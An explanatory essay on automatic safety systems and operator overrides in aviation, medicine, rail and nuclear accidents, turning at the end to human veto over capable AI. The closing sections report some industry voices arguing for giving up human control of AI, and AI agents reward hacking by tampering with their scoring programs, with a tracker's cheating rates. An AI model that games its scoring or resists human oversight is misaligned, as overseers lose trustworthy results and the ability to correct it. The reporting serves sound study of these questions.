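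Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the latest count as 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but some of the individual cases are convincing. Popular Science describes two from 2020 in which the pilots had passed out, and it is hard to see what else would have saved them. The software took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft.

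The laboratory, a developer of Auto GCAS, also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The 12 saves are not enough to confirm that figure without a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would constantly interfere with their work. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says Auto GCAS is designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In its first save, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, Air Force Magazine reports. By the time it acts, a pilot has almost no legitimate reason to continue. Pilots can still override it, according to Defence Blog. As with the Airbus autopilot, the protection works unless the pilot acts to stop it.

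### A drug alert that worked and delayed treatment

The best test of a nearly unavoidable alert is a randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding.

The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to a control group or to a group that received the strict alert. Clinicians in the strict group could not continue with the order without calling the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that 342 alerts appeared. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57.2% of alerts in the strict group and 13.5% in the control group.

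After six months, the university's review board, which protects research participants, stopped the trial. Four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately had received it late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. None came to harm, but the researchers considered the delays clinically important.

The strict group received 194 of the alerts. If its clinicians had responded like the control group, they would have given about 85 fewer desired responses, or 21 for each delayed treatment. The trial did not measure how many of those 85 drug combinations would have caused serious bleeding. If fewer than one in 21 would have, and a delay was as dangerous as a bleed, the alert did more harm than good. The ten-minute limit may also make the alert look more effective than it was, because clinicians may have re-entered some orders later, as doctors in Seoul often did.

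The board could identify the four patients whose treatment came late, but nobody could tell which patients, if any, would have bled without the alert. Stopping the trial was reasonable given the board's duty to those four patients, but it does not show that the strict alert was worse than the usual one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the drug trial, the software correctly identified the interaction but lacked information about the patient's needs. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX responded to a danger that did not exist. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) after finding that the new model was slightly more prone to a loss of control. If the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

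On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it took off from Jakarta. According to preliminary findings reported by Insurance Journal, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots raised it again with a switch that also briefly interrupted MCAS. MCAS then started again, and the cycle repeated more than two dozen times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same false reading kept the captain's stick shaker rattling throughout.

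The pilots could have disabled MCAS with an existing emergency procedure that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had effectively shut it off during the same emergency the night before and landed normally. But the pilots had to recognise the problem amid several other warnings, and Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals.

Even pilots who knew about MCAS could not always override it. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first accident. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand-operated wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

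Soon after take-off, the Lion Air crew faced much the same signs as the crew at Staines, with a rattling control column and a nose that kept dropping. The Staines crew shut off a system that was right, while the Lion Air crew failed to shut off one that was wrong, with fatal results in both cases. Telling pilots always to trust such a system, or always to distrust it, would not have prevented both accidents. The 1960s Trident had a better safeguard against false activation than the 737 MAX, because its stick pusher needed two sensors to agree.

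Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The new version acts only once for each high reading, and never so strongly that pilots can't counter it with the control column.

### Qantas flight 72

More sensors do not help if the software combines their readings badly. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began to send brief, false spikes in the angle of attack, while the other two worked correctly.

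To filter out such errors, the flight computers ignored any reading that jumped and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But they could accept a second spike as real if it was present just as that period ended. This happened, and the flight protections pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not about to occur. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without effect. The aircraft lost nearly 700 feet, and less than three minutes later its nose dropped again.

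People who were not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The two drops injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, though nobody died. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

Australian investigators knew of no other case of this flaw pushing the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The protections may well have prevented more harm than they caused. But the captain could see that the aircraft was not stalling and could not immediately act on what he saw. If he had been able to override the limit by pulling harder on the controls, he might have stopped the first drop sooner.

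### What separates the successes from the failures

Requiring two independent sensors to agree before a system acts makes false action much less likely, but the system misses more real dangers. Suppose that each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000 and misses a real danger one time in 1,000. If their faults are independent, a system that needs both to agree acts wrongly on one flight in 10 billion, instead of one in 100,000 with a single sensor, but it misses about two real dangers in 1,000 instead of one. Faults are not always independent. On the Air France flight, ice blocked several speed sensors at about the same time.

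A narrow task helps because it leaves fewer situations in which the system can be wrong. Auto GCAS acts only in the last moments before a crash, and the Airbus autopilot returns to the selected altitude once the other aircraft has passed. MCAS also had a narrow purpose, but it could act on the same false reading any number of times. The Pennsylvania alert covered a single pair of drugs and still blocked treatment for patients who urgently needed one of them, so the software needs information about the exceptions as well as the danger.

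Designers also need to know how often the system acts wrongly in real use. For Auto GCAS, the number of aircraft saved doesn't show this, because it leaves out unnecessary pull-ups. The drug trial is a better model. Its researchers compared the strict alert with ordinary practice and looked for harm as well as success, which is how they found the four delays within six months.

A wrong automatic action matters most when the operator has little time to reverse it. KTA distinguishes protective actions that could block another protection if they started by mistake from those that could not, such as a scram, and tells designers to avoid the first kind where possible. An unnecessary pull-up or short climb usually does an aircraft little harm, but an unnecessary push towards the ground can be fatal soon after take-off, and one at 37,000 feet injured more than 100 people. Hard limits on infusion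 pumps usually do little harm, because a nurse can correct a mistyped dose in seconds.

Blocking a drug can harm a patient who needs it at once. A hospital could keep a strict alert but have a pharmacist ready to answer immediately at any hour, or it could let doctors give an urgent first dose while the pharmacist checks the rest of the order. Either change would reduce the harm from wrong alerts while keeping correct ones hard to dismiss.

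## Whether operator error is the right verdict

Prosecutors and designers can give very different accounts of the same accident. Prosecutors want to know whether the operator involved did wrong, while designers who make an override harder assume that another operator could make the same mistake.

### The case for blaming the operator

A week after the collision at Bad Aibling, the lead prosecutor said it would not have happened if the dispatcher had followed the rules, "as bound by his duty". Another prosecutor spoke of "a single, terrible failure", according to DW's *Human error caused Bad Aibling train crash* (2016). They argued that a trained person had broken a clear rule.

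Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor at Three Mile Island, argued much the same two months after that accident. It admitted that a relief valve had failed, but said the plant had the means to cope and that the real cause was the operators' failure to follow correct procedures. This account comes from Charles Perrow, an organisational theorist and critic of the company, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Several reviews of the accident also listed the operators' competence among their major findings, according to the US National Academies, and the NRC then added training and licensing requirements.

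A verdict of operator error makes most sense when a rule works and nearly everyone obeys it. It is weaker when the rule is unclear, as it was in the Tupolev's flight manual, or when operators have been trained to do the wrong thing.

### The case for blaming the system

Perrow calls Three Mile Island a "normal accident", meaning one that is bound to happen eventually in a system with many parts that quickly disturb one another. In such an accident, several failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. The operators can't understand what is happening, so they assume it is something familiar and act accordingly. Their actions may look like errors only after experts have worked out what went wrong. Perrow later wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019).

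Perrow also explains why companies prefer other verdicts to "normal accident", which would mean accepting that there will be another. If one valve or one crew was at fault, the owner can correct the problem and keep running the plant.

Others who blame the system are less fatalistic. The same essay contrasts Perrow with the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who examines the same features of complex systems with more confidence. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) attributes the accident to management failures, particularly failures to pass on information. The memos that Babcock & Wilcox left unanswered support this explanation.

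Perrow replies that warnings stand out only afterwards. US plants were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the manager who had not answered the memos said they had been a low priority. Perrow's caution against hindsight is fair, but these memos described something that had already happened at a sister plant and proposed a way to prevent a recurrence, so they deserved more attention than a routine report.

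In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Some holes are mistakes and violations by the people at the controls. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker regards human error as a symptom, rather than the cause, of deeper trouble in an organisation.

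*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's example is autopilot certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, no certified equipment has malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame.

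Elish also describes an accident in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The story did not become public until about two years after the first overdose. By then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects operators to be most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a highly publicised accident.

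### Excuses and knowing violations

One objection to the system account is that it can excuse anybody. Uber's managers put the driver in Tempe in a job that people do badly, but Arizona's officials let them, and those officials were under pressure themselves. The human-factors consultant Marc Green defends the driver in *Death By Uber 4* but accepts that such a chain of causes has no objective end, so where investigators stop depends on their purpose.

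A company can use the same reasoning to protect itself. When a Swiss court convicted employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company involved in the Überlingen collision, Skyguide's interim head said the tragedy was due mainly to "systemic causes", according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*. Some defendants had blamed the controller during the trial, which also moved responsibility away from management.

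Another objection is that some people know they are taking an unjustified risk. Reason agrees, and rejects a "no blame" culture. Workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and lose respect for managers who let them continue. But Reason doesn't think every violation deserves punishment, and gives the example of three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage:

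- One uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires, but still misses the crack.
- Another saves effort by inspecting the aircraft from the ground with a torch.
- The last also uses a torch, but only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, and the aircraft is about to leave.

The last two technicians broke the same rule with the same result, but Reason blames only the one who was saving effort. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because the technician without equipment could have refused to approve the aircraft. The staff at Mottarone could likewise have closed the cable car when they could not repair its brake.

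The NHS's *A just culture guide*, written for British hospitals, asks both whether the accepted practice was workable and in routine use and whether the person knowingly departed from it.

### The substitution question

Reason recommends a test proposed by Johnston, an airline training captain and human-factors specialist. The test is to imagine replacing the operator with a coworker who has similar qualifications and experience, and to judge whether the substitute would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, blaming the operator only hides the problem that would have led the substitute to do the same. Another version is to ask the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same error.

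If everybody in a workplace takes the same reckless shortcut, this test excuses them all. Reason's foresight test, described in Vietnam Airlines training material, helps prevent this. Its first question is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a dangerous error more likely.

The answer to the substitution question is often a guess. The best evidence comes from real substitutes, such as another crew that faced nearly the same situation.

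| Accident | First public verdict | Later verdict | Who was punished | Would a competent substitute have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Human error | Poor training, control-room design and management misled the operators | The utility, but no operators | Very probably |
| Chernobyl | Operators' errors and violations | The reactor's design and a poor safety culture, including serious failings by staff | Six plant officials and staff, three of whom received ten-year sentences | Yes for pressing the shutdown button, uncertain for changing the test |
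| Überlingen | The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller too slowly | The controller's late order, the crew's manoeuvre and systemic failings | Four Skyguide employees | Quite possibly |
| Bad Aibling | The dispatcher broke the rules | The dispatcher's errors, outdated equipment and flawed rules | The dispatcher, with three and a half years in prison | Possibly for the override, unknown for the phone game |
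| Vanderbilt | Inspectors found failings at the hospital | A jury found the nurse criminally negligent | The nurse, with three years' probation and the loss of her licence | Yes for using the override, probably not for missing every later warning |
| Tempe | Uber was probably not at fault | The driver's inattention, with Uber's poor safety culture contributing | The driver, with three years' probation | Yes for losing attention, uncertain for streaming a show |
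| Mottarone | Staff blocked the brake to avoid interruptions | Broadly the same | The owner and two senior staff, none of whom will serve time in prison | Not one willing to follow the rule against carrying passengers |

The first verdict in most of these accidents blamed operators or other staff, as Elish would expect. Vanderbilt is an exception, because federal inspectors had publicly criticised the hospital before the nurse's arrest. But these are famous accidents, so they don't show how often first verdicts are unfair across accidents in general.

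### Real substitutes at Three Mile Island and Überlingen

The organisational account is most convincing for Three Mile Island. The crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake, and a Babcock & Wilcox employee had judged their response correct given their training. A different competent crew at Three Mile Island would probably not have changed the outcome.

No court convicted an operator over the accident. The NRC fined the utility, and in 1984 the utility pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests carried out before the accident.

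A Boeing 747 crew over Japan had earlier faced the same conflict as the Tupolev's crew, and had also followed the controller instead of the collision advisory. The other crew over Überlingen obeyed their advisory at once, but they had received no contrary order, so their response doesn't show what they would have done in the Tupolev.

The Tupolev's crew died in the collision. A man who lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller in 2004. In September 2007 the Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. It gave three managers suspended 12-month prison sentences and fined the head of the maintenance project 13,500 Swiss francs. The court acquitted four others, and The Independent reports that they included the controller who had been on a break.

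The court blamed the managers for letting one controller work alone. Reuters (2007) quotes the judge as saying that "a simple ban on coffee breaks would have been enough". The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the judge also refused to excuse the defendants because somebody else could have prevented the disaster. That reasoning is sound, since more than one person can be responsible for the same disaster.

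In July 2006, a German court had instead held the German state responsible because Germany had never validly transferred control of the airspace to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). The ruling settled who was legally answerable for the air traffic control service, but it explains very little about why the two aircraft collided.

Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* gives a more complicated explanation than the Swiss judge's. It says that maintenance that night had created an "error inducing" environment. The written instructions for the work did not explain how it would affect the night shift or the telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A systems manager was available to help, and another manager was there to coordinate with the technicians, but nobody had told the controller, who was therefore trying to do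 several people's jobs.

Johnson considered understaffing dangerous in combination with major technical work whose risks nobody had properly assessed, but not the root cause by itself. Adding staff can also backfire, because idle controllers may become bored and complacent. Two of the BFU's recommendations, on planning maintenance and on backup telephones, did not correspond to any of the causes it had listed. Johnson took this as a sign that this part of the accident needed more analysis.

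But Johnson accepts that nobody can run an experiment to show that a risk assessment would have revealed the hazards. Eurocontrol, by contrast, could simulate what would have happened if both crews had obeyed their advisories. An organisational failure may be more important to correct than an operator's error, yet harder to prove as a cause.

### Old and new accounts of Chernobyl

In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the Chernobyl plant's director, its chief engineer and its deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, to ten years each. Three others received shorter sentences. The court punished managers as well as people working on the night of the accident, but it still blamed the plant's staff for an accident that depended on a faulty design.

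The later findings have been slow to replace the original story. Muellner (2019), in *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, notes that influential organisations had finished their analyses before the 1992 revision, and that later publications often still emphasised the operators' violations. The prison sentences reinforced the impression that operators were to blame.

Looking beyond the operator does not make an account more accurate if the investigator has misunderstood what the operator did. Six years after the revision, Reason's own article still describes operators disabling one safety system after another in the last half hour. Reason uses this to illustrate a bad safety culture, so the explanation is organisational, but it relies partly on discredited facts.

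The answer to the substitution question depends on the decision. Almost any operator would have pressed the shutdown button, since nobody had told the operators that it could increase the reactor's power. It is much less clear that another senior engineer would have gone ahead at 200 MW without reviewing the test.

### Tempe, Vanderbilt and Bad Aibling

A few days after the crash in Tempe, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

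Green argues that Uber set the driver up to fail and that prosecutors should not have charged her. He finds it inconsistent that the NTSB accepted that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation, yet ranked Uber's failings below the driver's inattention. He suspects the NTSB ranked her inattention higher because she had the last chance to prevent the crash. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close in time to the crash, so timing can't fully justify the ranking.

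Green goes too far in concluding that the driver's looking away had no effect on the outcome. He disputes the police measurements and thinks many normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. But the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had time to brake. Even if that estimate is somewhat generous, watching the road would have given the driver a much better chance of avoiding the collision.

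The driver was also playing a television show, which is harder to excuse than letting her attention drift after 72 uneventful laps. Uber had caught other drivers breaking its phone policy, but without knowing how many it checked, we can't tell whether a typical driver in her place would have done the same. The job explains the temptation well, but she knowingly broke a rule that she could easily have followed.

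In March 2022 a jury convicted RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. It rejected the more serious charge of reckless homicide, which required finding that she had consciously ignored the danger. The verdict fits an error better than a knowing violation. Other nurses at Vanderbilt also used overrides to avoid delays, so another nurse in her place might well have done the same. But a competent nurse would probably have read the name on the vial or noticed the warning on its cap.

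An investigator testified that the hospital bore heavy responsibility, but it faced no criminal charges. Convicting only Vaught left out the people who could have changed how the cabinet was used.

A court sentenced the Bad Aibling dispatcher in December 2016 for negligent homicide and negligent bodily harm. Another dispatcher could easily have mistaken the blocked signal for a fault, given the equipment and the rules. But the Bad Aibling dispatcher knowingly broke the rules by playing a game on duty, which may deserve punishment even though the game's effect on the accident is uncertain.

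### The plea deals at Mottarone

The organisational account is weakest as an excuse at Mottarone. Commercial pressure helps to explain why staff left the clamps on with passengers aboard, but it does not make the decision an innocent mistake.

On 18 September 2025 a judge in Verbania accepted three plea deals, as reported by Camurani (2025), in *A Verbania tre patteggiamenti e due proscioglimenti per la tragedia del Mottarone*:

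- Luigi Nerini, the owner of the operating company, received three years and ten months.
- Enrico Perocchio, the technical director, received four years and 11 months.
- Gabriele Tadini, the head of operations, received four years and five months.

At a preliminary hearing, without a full trial, the judge also discharged Martin Leitner, vice-president of the maintenance company Leitner, and Peter Rabanser, its head of customer service. STOL reports that a defence lawyer said the ruling confirmed that neither the company nor its leadership was responsible in any way.

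The substitution question is a poor guide here if the substitute comes from the same workplace, where several people may have accepted the clamps. A competent operator from another cable car might have refused to carry passengers with the clamps on. The foresight test is clearer, because anyone who understood the brake could see that disabling it increased the danger.

### What punishment can change

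The threat of punishment might discourage someone from leaving clamps on a brake or watching television at the wheel, but it would have done little at Three Mile Island, where the operators thought they were protecting the reactor.

Punishment can also discourage people from reporting their mistakes. Reason considers trust the most important condition for a reporting system, and wants people to be able to report most errors without fear. A BEA captain's incomplete report of a near-accident before the Staines crash illustrates the harm that incomplete reporting can do, though nobody has shown that fear of punishment explains the omissions.

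### Whether the override still caused the harm

None of this changes the claim that an override caused an accident, if there is good evidence that the accident would not have happened without it. Poor training may explain why the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling, but the core was damaged because they did. Elish, who thinks the operators took too much of the blame, accepts that their actions led to the accident and made it worse.

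Operator error can be a symptom, as Dekker describes it, and also a cause, since the effect of one failure can cause the next. Under the European railway definition, bad training and the override it produced can both be causal factors. The definition does not determine which one an organisation should correct first or whom a court should punish.

Chernobyl is different because the technical evidence changed. Later findings about the control rods weakened the claim that blocking the turbine trip caused the disaster, and would have done so even if the staff had blocked it out of recklessness.

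## What the record implies for people overriding capable AI

At Three Mile Island, Bad Aibling and Mottarone, people caused harm by overriding equipment that was right. If an AI system makes better decisions than its supervisors, letting them overrule it may cause deaths in the same way.

### The argument for giving up the veto

Some people in the AI industry already argue along these lines, though they base their case on AI's performance rather than on accident reports. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes their argument that if AI has proved better than people at curing illness or averting disasters, insisting on human control makes little sense and may even be wrong. They give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

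Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 95% of cases and its supervisor in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100. The AI will be right in 19 of these and the supervisor in four. A supervisor who always overrides the AI when they disagree reduces the number of correct decisions from 95 to 80.

The veto helps only if the supervisor can distinguish enough of the four disagreements in which the AI is wrong from the 19 in which it is right, or if the AI's mistakes are much more harmful than the supervisor's. The supervisor's task gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time, it would be right in about 96% of disagreements.

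### Why an AI's advice differs from an interlock

The arithmetic depends on knowing how often the AI is right on the kind of question at hand. Engineers can often find this out for an interlock, which has one narrow task, but doing so is much harder for a general-purpose AI.

| | Typical interlock | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One condition, such as pressure in a vessel | Almost any question or task a user gives it |
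| Testability | Engineers can simulate the condition and check the response | Testers can try only a small sample of possible tasks |
| Time available | Often seconds, but a stop may leave plenty of time to check | From a fraction of a second to weeks, depending on the task |
| Reversibility | Usually holds the equipment in a safe state that people can leave later | May recommend or take steps that nobody can undo |
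| Whether the goal is known | Designers chose it, and engineers can read it in the logic | Training shapes it, and it may differ from what the user asked for |

The ways a system can fail are easier to list when its scope is narrow, although a narrow system can still be wrong, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. An AI that diagnoses pneumonia well may still give bad advice about a rare drug reaction, and a doctor can't tell this from its average score over many diseases.

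People sometimes have enough time to check an AI's advice, which is a reason to keep their veto. A pilot has seconds to respond to a collision advisory, but a company that receives an AI's plan for a new factory can spend a month checking it. Supervisors can also check some answers they could not have found themselves. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm it with one blood test.

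Most of the systems in this record stopped something or kept it from starting, so obeying them usually meant a delay. Following an AI's advice often means doing something new, such as giving a drug or deleting a file, which can be harder to reverse. In that situation, requiring human approval works more like an interlock, because it blocks the action until somebody has checked it.

AI mistakes can also be correlated. Hospitals using the same model may all get the same wrong answer on a difficult scan, whereas their doctors would misread it in different ways. Asking a second copy of the model would add little, just as five licensed operators at Davis-Besse were no better than one when they all trusted the same gauge.

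These differences depend more on the task than on the technology. Volvo's automatic braking used a camera to recognise pedestrians, but its task was narrow enough for engineers to test on a closed course. An AI restricted to such a task is more like an interlock than a general-purpose adviser.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two practical reasons for letting people override an algorithm: its data may contain errors, or a case may have unusual features that make the algorithm unreliable. It also gives a reason unrelated to accuracy, which is that people may consider a human decision more legitimate. A defendant might reasonably want a person to decide whether they go to jail even if a computer would make slightly fewer mistakes.

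### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on overriding predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the cases came from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial and made a recommendation about release. Judges saw both the score and the recommendation, and could override the recommendation.

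If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe how that defendant would have behaved if released. A simple comparison of outcomes would leave out all such cases, so the researchers developed quasi-experimental methods to allow for the missing outcomes.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, in both accuracy and fairness.

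*Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, reports that the study included 62 judges, so the successful group had only about six. These judges seem to have been better at identifying what mattered in the information the algorithm lacked. Removing every judge's power to override would probably have improved the city's decisions on average, but it would also have prevented this group from using its good judgment.

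Letting only the good judges override would be better, but a court would first have to identify them, which requires the same difficult analysis of missing outcomes. People also disagree about what counts as a good decision. A judge may release a risky defendant because detention would leave children without a parent. If that defendant then misses a hearing, the release counts against the judge in the study.

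Public pressure made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

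How often people follow an algorithm varies widely. *Man and machine* cites a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a risk score called the PSA 70% of the time. In one laboratory study, participants changed their own predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still considerably less accurate than the algorithm alone.

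### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together.

On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was small by the usual conventions, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. This measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

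The result of combining people and AI also depended on which was more accurate alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) sums up the pattern as "poor performers make poor supervisors". In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

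In the fake-review study, the AI alone got 73 answers in 100 right, while people who could override it got 69. They must therefore have spoiled four more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. For example, they might have fixed five of the AI's 27 mistakes and spoiled nine of its 73 correct answers. The overall scores do not show how many of each they changed.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence against assuming that human review always improves a decision. It is weaker evidence about today's AI, because the experiments ended in mid-2023. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, and human supervision tended to worsen results on tasks where the AI was better. But more capable systems may also explain their answers better, and people in many of the experiments had little practice with the AI or little reason to care about the result.

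More recent work found that people can contribute even when the AI is strong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes that partly cancelled out.

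This result is consistent with the meta-analysis. The researchers combined diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately, whereas a supervisor with a veto sees the AI's answer and can replace it. A hospital could keep the diagnoses separate by recording the doctor's before showing the AI's, and treat a disagreement as a reason for another test. This would take longer than a veto, and the researchers tested the method on written cases, not patients.

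### What Microsoft's diagnosis study can and cannot show

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system, MAI-DxO. The system diagnoses a case in steps, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order as it learns more (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

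| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Physicians working alone and without reference materials were right in 22% of the complex cases. In practice, such cases usually go to specialists or teams. The cases were simulated, so the study did not measure whether patients would have recovered.

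The AI scored far higher than the physicians, but the study did not test overrides, because no physician saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to accept it. Suppose they had each diagnosed the same 100 complex cases, and the AI got 83 right and the physicians 36. In at least 47 cases, the AI would have been right and the physicians wrong. The physicians might have caught all of the AI's 17 mistakes or none of them. If they had overridden the AI only when it was wrong and they were right, the final score would have been between 83 and 100. If they had always preferred their own diagnosis, it would have been 36.

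A planned study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston won't close this gap either. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To measure overrides, a trial would have to show MAI-DxO's diagnoses to only some physicians, and record which diagnoses they rejected and what happened to the patients.

### Accepting advice that is wrong

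Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake of following an AI that is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. For example, the nurse in San Francisco trusted a barcode scanner that confirmed a huge overdose.

Over-reliance arises in much the same way as the backup driver's complacency in Tempe. A reviewer who approves everything a reliable AI recommends will score very well on any measure that counts only correct decisions, but will add no protection.

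People supervising an AI can reject right recommendations or accept wrong ones, and reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right, and its supervisors reject 10% of the right ones and accept half of the wrong ones. They wrongly reject 95 and wrongly accept 25. Their employer then trains them to trust the AI, and they reject only 2% of the right recommendations but accept 90% of the wrong ones, so they wrongly reject 19 and wrongly accept 45. Total mistakes have fallen from 120 to 64, but this is an improvement only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

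Machines can also rely too much on people. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes the incident but does not yet give a probable cause.

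Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The Austin case resembles the railway accidents because the automatic stop was right and a person's decision ended it. But the agent was responding to a request for help from the software, which had low confidence in its reading of a sign. At Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn, a call to the dispatcher would have brought in someone with better information. In Austin, the car had cameras at the scene, but the preliminary report does not describe what the agent in Michigan could see.

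The case also does not show that Waymo would do better without remote agents. Austin's school district has reported several incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. A safer rule would be for the car to stay where it is when the agent's judgment about a school bus conflicts with the car's sensor data, which would delay the trip by a minute or so.

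### AI agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, sometimes look for ways around their own rules, which even a badly designed interlock does not do. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as tampering with the program that scores its work.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

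| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
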